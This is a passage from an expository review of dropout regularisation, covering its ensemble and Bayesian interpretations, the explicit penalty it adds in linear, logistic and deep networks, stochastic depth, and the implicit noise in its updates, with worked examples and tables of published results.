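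Ordinary dropout trains each thinned network to give the right answer by itself. Dropout boosting also updates only the current thinned network's weights, but to improve the whole ensemble's prediction, which it estimates by weight scaling. In the two-unit example, suppose that A is correct and the mask keeps only the second unit. This thinned network gives A a probability of 0.12, so the error signal under dropout is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The ensemble gives A a probability of 0.73, so the signal under dropout boosting is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

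If the noise alone produced dropout's benefit, dropout boosting should work about as well as dropout. The team took 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and layer size, and used each to train one MNIST network with dropout, one with dropout boosting and one with plain SGD. Dropout was consistently better than SGD. Dropout boosting was not significantly different from SGD (p > 0.7), although a few of its networks did very well.

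This is good evidence that random masks are not enough. It is weaker evidence for averaging, because the control, dropout boosting, removes two other things along with the ensemble-style training. First, a unit no longer has to be useful without its usual partners, since the training signal accounts for the missing units' average contribution. Second, dropout's hidden penalty on the weights is gone. In the two-unit example, dropout minimises the average loss of the thinned networks (the negative log probability of A), which is 0.74, while dropout boosting minimises the loss of the scaled network, which is 0.31. The difference of 0.43 acts as the penalty. Warde-Farley and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit comes from the ensemble and how much from units learning to work in many contexts.

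### Bagging and separately trained networks

Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each model on its own random resample of the training set, usually to convergence, and averages the predictions. Hinton and colleagues called dropout an extreme form of bagging, in which each model trains on a single example. But unlike bagged models, thinned networks share weights. At p = 0.5, two random thinned networks have about half of their hidden units in common.

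Warde-Farley and colleagues tested what weight sharing contributes to dropout. Their best dropout network had an MNIST test error of 1.06 per cent. They then used the same settings to train 360 separate networks, each with its own resample of the data and one random mask fixed throughout training. Averaging all 360 gave an error of 1.66 per cent, much worse than the dropout network.

The separate networks may have been at a disadvantage, because the team had chosen the settings to suit dropout. The small size of the ensemble is a less convincing explanation, because the part of the averaged-error formula that shrinks as networks are added is already divided by 360, so a larger ensemble would probably have helped little. The more likely reason is that shared weights make each thinned network better. An update to one also changes the others, so a thinned network that never trains still benefits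 from the whole data set, while each separate network had to learn everything from its own resample. Hinton and colleagues considered this sharing a much better regulariser than shrinking the weights towards zero.

Because the thinned networks share weights, they tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much averaging them can help. Averaging separately trained networks can still reduce the error further. On ImageNet, Srivastava and colleagues report an error of 40.7 per cent for a single convolutional network with dropout and 38.1 per cent for an average of five such networks. The five should have done hardly better than one if dropout had already supplied the full benefit of an ensemble.

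Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the two kinds of ensemble more directly, although on toy problems and with uncertainty as the measure. They fitted small networks to noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving a gap in the middle without data. They kept dropout on at test time and used the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. This spread was about as wide in the gap as near the data. When they pooled networks trained from different random starting points, the spread widened in the gap, as it should, and its shape was better still when the pooled networks used no dropout. So the thinned networks from a single training run gave similar predictions in a region where the predictions from separate runs differed. The experiment used one drop rate, 0.15, and does not establish which ensemble predicts more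 accurately on images.

Huang and colleagues also interpret stochastic depth as an ensemble, made up of networks with different depths. A network with 54 blocks contains 2⁵⁴ smaller networks, about 18 quadrillion, and each mini-batch trains one of them. With their keep probabilities, most of the networks trained have between 34 and 46 blocks, so training mostly covers a limited range of depths. Scaling the blocks' corrections at test time gives the exact average output if every block is linear, because the blocks drop out independently. Real blocks contain ReLUs, so the average is only approximate. As with dropout, the networks also share their weights.

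### The Bayesian reading

Dropout gives every mask a weight that depends only on p, however well or badly the thinned network fits the data. Bayesian averaging takes the fit into account. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what is plausible before seeing any data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, and the prediction is an average over the posterior. Calculating this exactly is impractical for large networks. Variational inference instead takes a simpler distribution Q and makes it as close as possible to the posterior, by minimising

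$$-E_Q\big[\log \Pr(\text{answers} \mid \text{inputs}, \omega)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{prior}),$$

where ω stands for all the weights and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second discourages straying from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout and an L2 penalty approximately minimises an objective of this kind. Their Q takes a fixed weight matrix and sets random columns to zero. Each column holds one unit's outgoing weights, so this is the same as dropping units. The first term then becomes the average loss under random masks, which ordinary dropout estimates with one mask per example. The second term reduces approximately to an L2 penalty on the fixed weights, with coefficient

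$$\lambda = \frac{p\, l^2}{2N\tau}.$$

Here N is the number of training examples, τ is the inverse of the noise variance in the answers, and l is the prior's length-scale, which is larger when the prior is concentrated on smaller weights. The penalty therefore acts as the prior. If N doubles, λ should halve, because the prior matters less when there is more data. This is a reason to use dropout and an L2 penalty together, as parts of one objective. But the derivation does not predict how much each reduces test error, so it does not imply that their gains add up.

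Under this interpretation, the spread of predictions across masks should measure the network's uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani tested this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, a network with weight scaling predicted an implausible value with no sign of uncertainty. With dropout left on at test time, the prediction was still implausible, but it varied widely across masks, indicating high uncertainty. This result looks more favourable than that of Djupskås and colleagues, perhaps because the outputs of ReLU networks can grow with distance from the data, and the effect of a mask grows with them.

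### Does the dropout distribution behave like a posterior?

The main objection is that a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, and dropout's distribution does not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the entire data set leaves dropout's distribution unchanged. Training minimises an average loss, which duplicates don't affect, and the masks depend only on the drop rate.

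Take a network with a single weight w, an input that is always 1 and an answer that is always 1. If p = 0.5 and the surviving input is doubled, the output is 2w or 0, and the average squared error is

$$(w-1)^2 + w^2.$$

The best weight is 0.5, so the output is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Its standard deviation is 0.5 however many examples the network is trained on. The proof keeps the L2 coefficient fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's coefficient falls as the number of examples grows. Using their coefficient wouldn't support the interpretation in this example either, because a weaker penalty lets the weight grow, which slightly increases the standard deviation.

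Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already conceded in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed drop rate is a problem. They argue that the rate must be tuned to the data and should fall towards zero as the amount of data grows. They replace the zeros and ones of the mask with continuous values, most of them close to 0 or 1, so that gradient descent can learn the drop rate along with the weights. An extra term in the loss pulls the rate towards 0.5, with a strength proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of data points. On noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 with ten points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the uncertainty was also lower with more data.

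This answers the objection for dropout with a learned rate, but not for the common practice of fixing p at 0.5. Osband and colleagues add that even with a learned rate, there is no guarantee of how quickly dropout approaches the exact posterior.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out that Q puts all its probability on particular weight settings to which a continuous prior gives probability zero, so the KL divergence between Q and the prior is undefined. They repair this by spreading Q out slightly, subtracting a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, and letting the spread shrink to zero. This keeps the training objective, but the objective is no longer a lower bound on the probability of the data. They suggest that this is why practitioners usually have to tune the prior's settings on held-out data.

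Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, fitted a model with ten weights, for which dropout allows only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. None was the true function, so dropout gave it zero probability. Almost any finite ensemble, even a good one, would do the same, so this is an argument against calling the distribution a posterior, not against averaging. Their more damaging objection is that dropout always produces many separate peaks, even if the true posterior has only one, because all 1,024 functions come from a single weight vector with different entries set to zero.

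Srivastava and colleagues measured how far dropout falls short of Bayesian averaging on a genetics problem. The task was to use features of RNA to predict how cells in different tissues splice it. The data set was small, with 2,932 training examples of 1,014 inputs each, which favours Bayesian methods. The score, called code quality, is in bits, and higher is better.

| Method | Code quality (bits) |
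|---|---|
| Neural network with early stopping | 440 |
| Neural network with dropout | 567 |
| Bayesian neural network | 623 |

Dropout closed about 69 per cent of the gap between the early-stopped network and the Bayesian one. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the averaging method, because the dropout networks had thousands of hidden units and the Bayesian network had only a few tens. The scores for the early-stopped and Bayesian networks also came from an earlier study by a different team.

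## The penalty that dropout adds to the loss

Training with dropout minimises the average loss over all masks. The dropout penalty is this average minus the loss of the full network. In simple models, we can write the penalty as a formula and compare it with an L2 penalty.

### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number by adding up input features, each multiplied by a weight. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of feature j in training example i, $y_i$ the correct answer and $w_j$ the weight. If dropout acts on the inputs and we divide the survivors by p, the prediction under a random mask is

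$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{r_{ij}}{p}\, x_{ij}.$$

The factor $r_{ij}/p$ has mean 1, so the average prediction is the ordinary one, $w \cdot x_i$. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance:

$$E(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 = (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}_i).$$

The mask entries are independent, so the variances of the separate features add up. Since $r_{ij}/p$ has variance (1 − p)/p, feature j contributes $\frac{1-p}{p} w_j^2 x_{ij}^2$. Summing over the training set gives

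$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_j s_j w_j^2, \qquad s_j = \sum_i x_{ij}^2.$$

Here $s_j$ is the squared length of feature column j, the list of that feature's values across the training set. Linear regression with an L2 penalty is called ridge regression, so dropout on the inputs is, on average, ridge regression with each squared weight in the penalty multiplied by $s_j$. This result is exact for the average loss, but it doesn't describe the randomness of individual updates.

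At p = 0.5, the formula gives average dropout losses of 5² + 4² = 41 for network A and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for network B, the same values as in the discussion of co-adaptation. The penalty is large when big contributions cancel one another.

To see how dropout differs from ordinary ridge regression, suppose the features are uncorrelated, so that the sum of $x_{ij}x_{ik}$ over the training set is zero for every pair of features. We can then choose each weight separately. Let $b_j$ be the least-squares coefficient, the best weight without any penalty. Dropout minimises

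$$s_j (w_j - b_j)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\, s_j w_j^2,$$

and the solution is $w_j = p\, b_j$. The column length $s_j$ multiplies both terms, so it cancels. An L2 penalty of $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$ instead leads to

$$w_j = \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda}\, b_j.$$

The table shows what fraction of the least-squares coefficient remains for a long column and a short one.

| Method | s = 100 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
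| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The L2 penalty shrinks the coefficients more sensibly than dropout here. If the answers contain random noise, the variance of a least-squares coefficient is proportional to 1/s, so the short column's coefficient has a hundred times the variance of the other. L2 shrinks this less reliable coefficient and leaves the other almost unchanged, whereas dropout halves both. When features are uncorrelated, dropout only multiplies every prediction by p.

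More data makes every $s_j$ larger, so a fixed λ has less and less effect on the summed loss. Dropout still halves the coefficients, which is consistent with Osband and colleagues' objection to the Bayesian interpretation.

Dropout shrinks a signal less when many correlated features carry it. If k identical features carry the same signal and their least-squares weights add up to b, the dropout weights at p = 0.5 add up to bk/(k + 1), which is half of b for one feature and nine tenths for nine. An L2 penalty has the same tendency, and if all columns have the same squared length s, the two methods are identical, with λ = s(1 − p)/p. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point out that statisticians routinely rescale columns to equal length before they apply an L2 penalty, which gives them the average effect of dropout without random masks.

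Adding noise to the features, instead of multiplying them by it, gives an ordinary L2 penalty. If every feature receives independent noise with variance σ², the prediction's variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_j w_j^2$ whatever the feature values are. Bishop showed in 1995 that small additive noise on the inputs acts as a Tikhonov penalty, which penalises a model for changing its output steeply as the inputs change. In a linear model, that steepness is the size of the weights. Dropout's noise is proportional to the feature's value, which is why $s_j$ appears in its penalty.

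### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability P of one of two classes by passing the score $z = w \cdot x$ through the logistic curve, $P = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. With the label y equal to 0 or 1, its loss is

$$\log(1 + e^z) - yz.$$

Dropout on the inputs makes z random but leaves its average unchanged, so the average of yz doesn't change either. The penalty is therefore the average of $\log(1+e^z)$ over masks, minus its value without dropout. It doesn't depend on the label, and it is never negative because $\log(1+e^z)$ is convex.

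The penalty has no simple exact formula, but Wager and colleagues approximated it. When a curve bends, random noise raises its average by about half the curvature times the variance of the noise. The curvature of $\log(1+e^z)$ is P(1 − P), so the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{2p} \sum_i P_i(1-P_i) \sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2.$$

In the two-unit example, the weight-scaled contributions are 2 and −1, and P is 0.731. The formula gives ½ × 0.197 × (4 + 1) = 0.49, while the exact penalty is 0.43. Wager and colleagues found the approximation generally very accurate, though it tends to be too high when P is near 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions.

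The penalty is smaller for confident predictions because P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.01 at P = 0.99. At high confidence the loss curve is nearly straight, so the effects on the loss of masks that raise the score and masks that lower it nearly cancel. The penalty thus favours both small weights and confident predictions, whereas an L2 penalty favours only small weights.

Rare features have a smaller penalty because dropping an input that is already zero has no effect. Suppose a feature equals 1 when a word is present and 0 otherwise, the word appears in 4 of 100 documents, and the model assigns P = 0.95 to each of those four. At p = 0.5, the penalty on the feature's squared weight has a coefficient of ½ × 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. For a word in all 100 documents, with P = 0.5 throughout, the coefficient is 12.5. An L2 penalty has the same coefficient for both.

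This advantage depends on how confident the predictions are in the examples where a feature is active. A rare word gets less of it if the model's predictions are uncertain whenever the word appears. Wager and colleagues therefore say that dropout favours rare features that are "positively co-adapted with other features", meaning that together they produce confident predictions. This does not fit easily with the idea that dropout simply breaks up co-adaptation.

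They tested the prediction about rare features on simulated data. The data had 50 useful features in five groups of ten, with each group active in 4 per cent of examples. Another 1,000 features were always active but contained only noise. All feature columns had the same expected squared length, so rescaling them could not explain a difference between the methods. They trained on 75 examples in each of 100 runs, with a drop rate of 0.9 and penalty settings close to the best for each method.

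| Test accuracy | L2 penalty | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with useful features active | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| All examples | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The overall difference is small because in 80 per cent of examples no useful feature was active and the label was a coin flip. On the remaining examples, which give a clearer comparison, dropout gained seven percentage points. The simulation shows that the mechanism can matter, but not how often it does, because Wager and colleagues designed the data to suit dropout.

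Real documents also contain many rare, informative words. On each of six text-classification data sets, the dropout penalty gave test accuracy 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points higher than L2 did. These runs used the approximate formula and no random masks, so the improvement came from the penalty alone. Since the penalty doesn't depend on labels, the team could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which raised accuracy further on five of the data sets and lowered it on the sixth.

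Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, found that the exact penalty for linear classifiers can behave quite unlike L2. It can remain bounded as the weights grow. With a single input equal to 1 and p = 0.5, for example, the logistic penalty approaches ½ log 2, about 0.35, as the weight grows. The penalty can also fall as a weight moves away from zero. If two inputs both equal 1 and the first has a weight of 2, raising the second weight from 0 to 1 lowers the exact penalty from 0.23 to 0.16, because the prediction becomes more confident, whereas an L2 penalty would rise from 4λ to 5λ.

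The dropout penalty may therefore not be convex (bowl-shaped). For these linear models, the sum of the loss and the penalty is still convex if the original loss is, so dropout doesn't create separate valleys for the optimiser to get stuck in. Helmbold and Long also proved that whether dropout or L2 works better depends on the data distribution.

### Deep networks

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extended the approximation to deep networks. In a hidden layer with outputs $h_j$, dropout with rescaling adds noise to each output, with mean zero and variance $\frac{q}{1-q}h_j^2$. (The paper prints the variance factor as q/(q − 1), which would be negative.) As in logistic regression, the noise raises the average loss by about half the curvature times the variance, where the curvature is now the second derivative of the loss with respect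 to $h_j$.

That curvature has two sources: the loss function bends, and so may the network between the hidden layer and the output. Wei and colleagues keep only the part due to the loss function. For one training example, this gives

$$R \approx \frac{q}{2(1-q)} \sum_j h_j^2\; J_j^{\top} H\, J_j.$$

The factors have the following meanings:

- q/(1 − q) sets the strength of the noise. It is 0.25 at a drop rate of 0.2 and 1 at a drop rate of 0.5.
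- $h_j^2$ is the squared output of the unit. A mask has no effect on a unit whose output is zero, and a large effect on one whose output is large.
- $J_j$ is a list of numbers, one for each output of the network, that gives how fast that output changes as $h_j$ changes.
- H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For a softmax classifier, its diagonal entries are $P_k(1-P_k)$, where $P_k$ is the probability of class k.

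The product $h_j J_j$ estimates how much the outputs would change if unit j were removed. The penalty is a weighted sum of the squares of these changes over the units, so it is small when no single unit has much effect on an uncertain prediction. Suppose a unit outputs 2 and affects only one class's score, which rises by 1.5 when the unit's output rises by 1. At q = 0.5, its penalty is ½ × 4 × 2.25 × 0.25 = 1.125 if that class has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.045 if the probability is 0.99. The weighting by H appears to matter, because Wei and colleagues' language models did much worse when the penalty treated all output classes alike.

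When dropout acts on several layers, the approximate penalty is the sum of the layers' separate penalties. The same formula covers the simpler models. In logistic regression, $h_j$ is an input, $J_j$ is its weight and $H$ is $P(1 - P)$. With squared error and dropout only in the last hidden layer, the formula is exact and gives the sum of squared flows that Arora and colleagues used to measure how evenly units contribute.

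In other cases the formula is only a guide, because it assumes the noise is small, and removing a unit is not a small change. It also leaves out the effect of a mask switching a later ReLU on or off. The exact penalty can be negative, but the approximate one cannot, because H is positive semidefinite.

### Where the penalty behaves differently from L2

Helmbold and Long (2017) derived exact properties of the penalty in deep ReLU networks with squared error. One is that the penalty does not depend on the units in which the inputs are measured. If we record a duration in seconds instead of minutes, the input becomes 60 times larger. Dividing its first-layer weights by 60 keeps the output the same under every mask, so the average dropout loss is unchanged.

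The effect of an L2 penalty does depend on the units of the input. Suppose a network with one hidden layer is trained on two examples, an input of 0 with the answer 0 and an input of x with the answer 1. The loss is the average squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. Helmbold and Long's calculation implies that the two outputs of the network that minimises this loss differ by 1 − 2λ/x, or by 0 if this is negative. With λ = 0.5 and x = 1, every weight is zero and both outputs are the same. If we express the same input in smaller units, so that x = 10, the outputs differ by 0.9.

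They also compared the methods in ten small training runs, with the inputs rescaled by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The training error depended on the scale with weight decay but not with dropout. Scale can still affect dropout networks in practice, because very small inputs make gradient descent slow and very large ones make it unstable.

The dropout penalty also doesn't depend on how a network divides the scale of its weights between layers. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every thinned network's output the same, provided that the biases change to match. This rescaling does change the L2 penalty. For example, two successive weights of 1 and 1 have a sum of squares of 2, but 10 and 0.1 have a sum of squares of 100.01. Arora and colleagues prove that on some data distributions the dropout penalty is at most 1 even though the weights are arbitrarily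 large. A small dropout penalty therefore doesn't guarantee small weights, which a weight penalty or a max-norm constraint can still limit.

Depth also affects the two penalties differently. Suppose a network has two inputs equal to 1, two units in every hidden layer and all weights equal to 1. Each layer doubles the values, so a network with d layers of weights outputs $2^d$. If this is the correct answer, the dropout penalty at p = 0.5 is

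$$4^d\,(1.5^d - 1).$$

The dropout penalty rises from 152 with three layers to 42,560 with six, while the sum of squared weights rises only from 10 to 22. Helmbold and Long describe the dropout penalty as growing exponentially with depth and the weight decay penalty as growing roughly linearly.

But much of the growth comes from the output. For a six-layer network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units in each hidden layer and equal weights, the factor in brackets is about 0.006 instead of 10.4. If the output stays the same, adding layers to such a wide network barely increases the penalty in absolute terms. So the result shows that dropout penalises large outputs, which deep networks can produce from small weights, but not that dropout is always severe in deep networks.

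The penalty can even be negative. Helmbold and Long give a network with inputs 1 and −1, two hidden ReLU units and all weights equal to 1. The inputs cancel, so the full network outputs 0. If the correct answer is 8, its squared error is 64. At p = 0.5, a mask that drops only the negative input makes the network output 8, which is correct. Two other masks make it output 4, and the remaining thirteen leave it at 0. The average squared error is

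$$\frac{1}{16}(0) + \frac{2}{16}(16) + \frac{13}{16}(64) = 54,$$

so the penalty is −10. If the correct answer is 0 instead, the same weights have a penalty of +6. Unlike the penalty in logistic regression, this one depends on the label.

A higher drop rate doesn't always mean a larger penalty. When the correct answer is 8, the penalty in this network is −5.3 at a drop rate of 0.2, −10 at 0.5 and +22.4 at 0.8. At moderate rates, the masks often remove the negative input and improve the output. At high rates, dropout multiplies the few remaining units by such large factors that the output varies widely.

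These examples show only that the penalty can be negative. A negative penalty requires at least one negative weight, input or bias. It also requires the full network to have some error on the example, because if the network fits the example exactly, its squared error is zero and the average over masks cannot be lower. Negative penalties therefore matter most early in training, or for examples that the network never fits.

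### Low rank and the capacity of a network

Dropout has a different effect in models that multiply weights together. For example, a film recommender may describe each user and each film by d numbers, called factors. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's factors by the film's matching factor and adds up the products. Dropout removes whole factors at random, each with probability q. Its penalty is q/(1 − q) times the sum of the factors' average squared contributions to a rating.

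Many choices of factors give the same table of predicted ratings, and dropout favours the one with the smallest penalty. Arora and colleagues build on work by Cavazza and colleagues and by Mianjy and colleagues, who showed that this smallest penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\sum_k \sigma_k\right)^2$$

when all entries of the table count equally. The numbers $\sigma_k$ are the table's singular values, which measure the strengths of the separate patterns that make it up. The number of nonzero singular values is the table's rank.

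Suppose one table has singular values 2 and 0, and another has √2 and √2. The squared entries add up to 4 in both tables, so an L2 penalty on the entries is the same for both. The square of the sum of the singular values is 4 for the first table and 8 for the second. Dropout therefore favours a low-rank table, with one strong pattern instead of several weaker ones. When some users and films have more ratings than others, Arora and colleagues obtain the same kind of penalty, with the rows and columns weighted by how often they occur.

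Weight decay also favours low rank when it acts on the factors. The L2 penalty for a pattern of strength σ is smallest when the strength is divided equally between the user's and the film's factors, and this smallest penalty is proportional to σ. The total L2 penalty is then proportional to the sum of the singular values. In these models, much of the effect of dropout and weight decay may therefore overlap.

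The 1/d multiplier weakens the penalty as the model gains factors, because the model can spread each pattern over more of them. We therefore expect larger models to need a higher drop rate. Arora and colleagues found this on MovieLens, a collection of 10 million film ratings, averaging 50 runs for each setting.

| Number of factors | Error without dropout, end of training | Error without dropout, best point | Lowest error with dropout | Best drop rate tested |
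|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.3 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.4 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors on test ratings. Early stopping could not replace dropout, even though the researchers used the test set to choose the stopping point for the model without dropout. They also chose the drop rates in this table by test error, but at 190 factors every rate from 0.2 to 0.4 beat the model without dropout at the end of training by at least 0.059.

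Having several layers doesn't guarantee low rank. Arora and colleagues cite a result by Mianjy and Arora that, in deep networks with linear units and a single output, the smallest dropout penalty for a given function only scales the whole solution down, as it did for uncorrelated features in linear regression. Whether dropout is useful therefore depends on how the model combines its weights.

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Arora and colleagues link the penalty to capacity. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well some network in a class can match purely random labels. A class that can match them well can also fit accidents of the training sample. If the flows of the hidden units add up to at most α, the expected complexity is at most

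$$2\alpha \sqrt{\frac{\text{rank}}{\beta n}},$$

where n is the number of training examples, the rank counts the independent directions in the inputs, and β, which is at most ½, measures how much of a unit's signal survives the ReLU. Dropout limits α because the square of the total flow is at most the number of units times the sum of squared flows. Halving α halves the bound, as does quadrupling the number of examples.

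Earlier bounds for dropout networks also assumed a limit on the size of the weights, which dropout doesn't provide. This bound avoids that assumption but requires β to be well above zero. Among networks that distinguished the digits 4 and 7, those with a smaller α/√n had a smaller generalisation gap. This supports using the bound to rank networks, but it doesn't establish that the bound is close to the actual gap.

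### Stochastic depth

Skipping whole blocks creates a similar penalty. Hayou and Ayed (2021), in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth*, analysed residual networks in which each of L blocks has its output divided by √L. If block l survives with probability $p_l$, stochastic depth adds approximately

$$\frac{1}{2L} \sum_l p_l(1-p_l)\, \zeta_l^{\top} H\, \zeta_l,$$

where $\zeta_l$ estimates how much the network's output would change without block l. This is Wei and colleagues' formula with blocks in place of units. The factor is p(1 − p) instead of (1 − p)/p because stochastic depth doesn't enlarge the surviving blocks during training. For given weights, the penalty is therefore largest when every block survives half the time.

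Researchers often fix the average number of surviving blocks to save computing time. Hayou and Ayed proved that, in very wide networks with random starting weights, all blocks are equally important on average. With that average fixed and the blocks equally important, the penalty is largest when every block has the same survival probability, p. In Huang and colleagues' schedule, p falls linearly from 1 to 0.5, so 75 per cent of the blocks survive on average. The average value of p(1 − p) is 0.167, compared with 0.188 for a uniform schedule that keeps the same share of blocks.

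The team compared the schedules in a 110-layer residual network, with four runs for each setting. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Average share of blocks kept | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no stochastic depth) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 28.4 | 36.5 |

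The uniform schedule did better at each of these levels, as we would expect if a larger penalty helped. But the penalty isn't the only difference between the schedules, because at an average of 0.5 the linear schedule almost never trains its last blocks. A larger penalty also doesn't always help, since at 0.5, where its penalty is largest, the uniform schedule did worse than no stochastic depth.

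In the original, unscaled design, stochastic depth may also help by making very deep networks easier to train. Hayou and Ayed calculated that, at the start of training, the squared size of the gradient doubles with each block as it passes backwards through a wide network. With a survival probability of 0.5, it grows by a factor of 1.5 per block, so after 50 blocks it is about 1.8 million times smaller than it would be without stochastic depth. Dividing the blocks' outputs by √L also prevents this explosive growth, even without stochastic depth, so this effect probably doesn't explain the gains in the table.

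### A penalty in place of random masks

If the penalty accounts for dropout's benefit, we should be able to add it to the loss directly and train without masks. Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) tried this in Transformers in *Explicit Dropout*. A Transformer divides an image into patches and computes a query, a key and a value vector for each patch. In the attention step, the match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value the first receives. A small feed-forward network then processes each patch separately.

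Agrawal and colleagues wrote separate penalties for the queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers, each with its own adjustable strength. Each penalty is meant to equal half the average squared difference between a layer's result with and without a mask. For the values, with inputs X and weights W, their formula amounts to

$$\frac{q^2}{2}\,\lVert X W^{\top} \rVert^2,$$

or q²/2 times the sum of the squared results.

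This formula leaves out an important part of dropout because its derivation treats the mask entries of any two inputs as independent, even when the two are the same input. The chance of dropping both is q² if they are different inputs, but q if they are the same one. Correcting this adds a term proportional to q(1 − q) times the sum of squared individual contributions, the same kind of term as in linear regression.

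Networks A and B show why the missing term matters. Both output 1, so at q = 0.2 the published formula gives each a penalty of 0.02. But the corrected average is 3.3 for network A, whose contributions are 5 and −4, and 0.06 for network B. The published penalty discourages large results, but not large contributions that cancel each other. Similarly, the formulas for queries and keys reduce to the same penalty on the squared attention scores.

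The team tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They used a seven-layer Transformer with a drop rate of 0.2 and five random seeds. DropKey, an existing method, randomly masks the keys in attention.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks, feed-forward layers only | 85.14 ± 0.63 | 59.01 ± 1.13 |
| Random masks, feed-forward layers and DropKey | 85.45 ± 0.41 | 59.11 ± 1.23 |
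| Penalty, feed-forward layers only | 86.14 ± 0.36 | 56.81 ± 2.84 |
| Penalty, feed-forward layers and values | 86.38 ± 0.44 | 55.15 ± 0.84 |

The best penalty beat the best random masks by 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but lost to them by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that penalising the values is especially helpful on complex tasks such as CIFAR-100, but their results contradict this. Penalising the queries or keys gave lower accuracy on both data sets than penalising the feed-forward layers alone.

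The penalty also had an advantage on CIFAR-10, because the researchers tuned its strength on held-out data but kept the drop rate at 0.2. They didn't report results for a network without any form of dropout, so we can't tell how much either method improved on ordinary training. The experiment also can't isolate the value of random masks. Besides the missing term, the new penalty lacks the factors J and H in Wei and colleagues' formula, so it doesn't depend on how later layers use a result or how uncertain the prediction is. The lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 could come from these simplifications, the loss of random noise in the updates, or both.

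## The noise that dropout adds to the updates

A penalty in the loss can reproduce only the average effect of dropout's masks. Each real update uses particular masks, so it also contains randomness that the average leaves out. If L is the full network's loss, P the dropout penalty and $L_r$ the loss under mask r, then

$$\nabla L_r = \nabla L + \nabla P + \xi_r,$$

where the noise $\xi_r$ averages to zero over masks. The penalty effect of dropout comes from $\nabla P$. The noise effect is whatever $\xi_r$ does to training beyond that. (Wei and colleagues call them the explicit and the implicit effect.)

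In the earlier network with a single weight w, suppose the input and the correct answer both equal 1. At w = 1 the full network gives the correct answer, so its gradient is zero. With dropout at p = 0.5, the gradient of the squared error is 4 if the mask keeps the input and 0 if it doesn't. The average, 2, is the gradient of the penalty, and the differences of +2 and −2 from that average are the noise. If we averaged the gradient over many masks before each update, the noise would disappear and the penalty's gradient of 2 would remain.

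### Averaging over several masks

Wei and colleagues used this idea to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the noise. For each training example they drew k dropout masks, averaged the k losses, and made one update. The expected loss is the same for every k, but the variance of the dropout noise falls by a factor of k. If only the penalty mattered, changing k should not affect performance.

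They trained LSTMs, networks that read text word by word and carry a memory forward, on two small text collections. Penn Treebank has about 890,000 tokens (words or similar units) and WikiText-2 has about 2.1 million. The drop rate was 0.4. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words would have a perplexity of 100.

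| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| L2 penalty, tuned | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per example | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per example | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Ordinary dropout, one mask | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Penalty formula, no masks | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Penalty formula plus matched noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |

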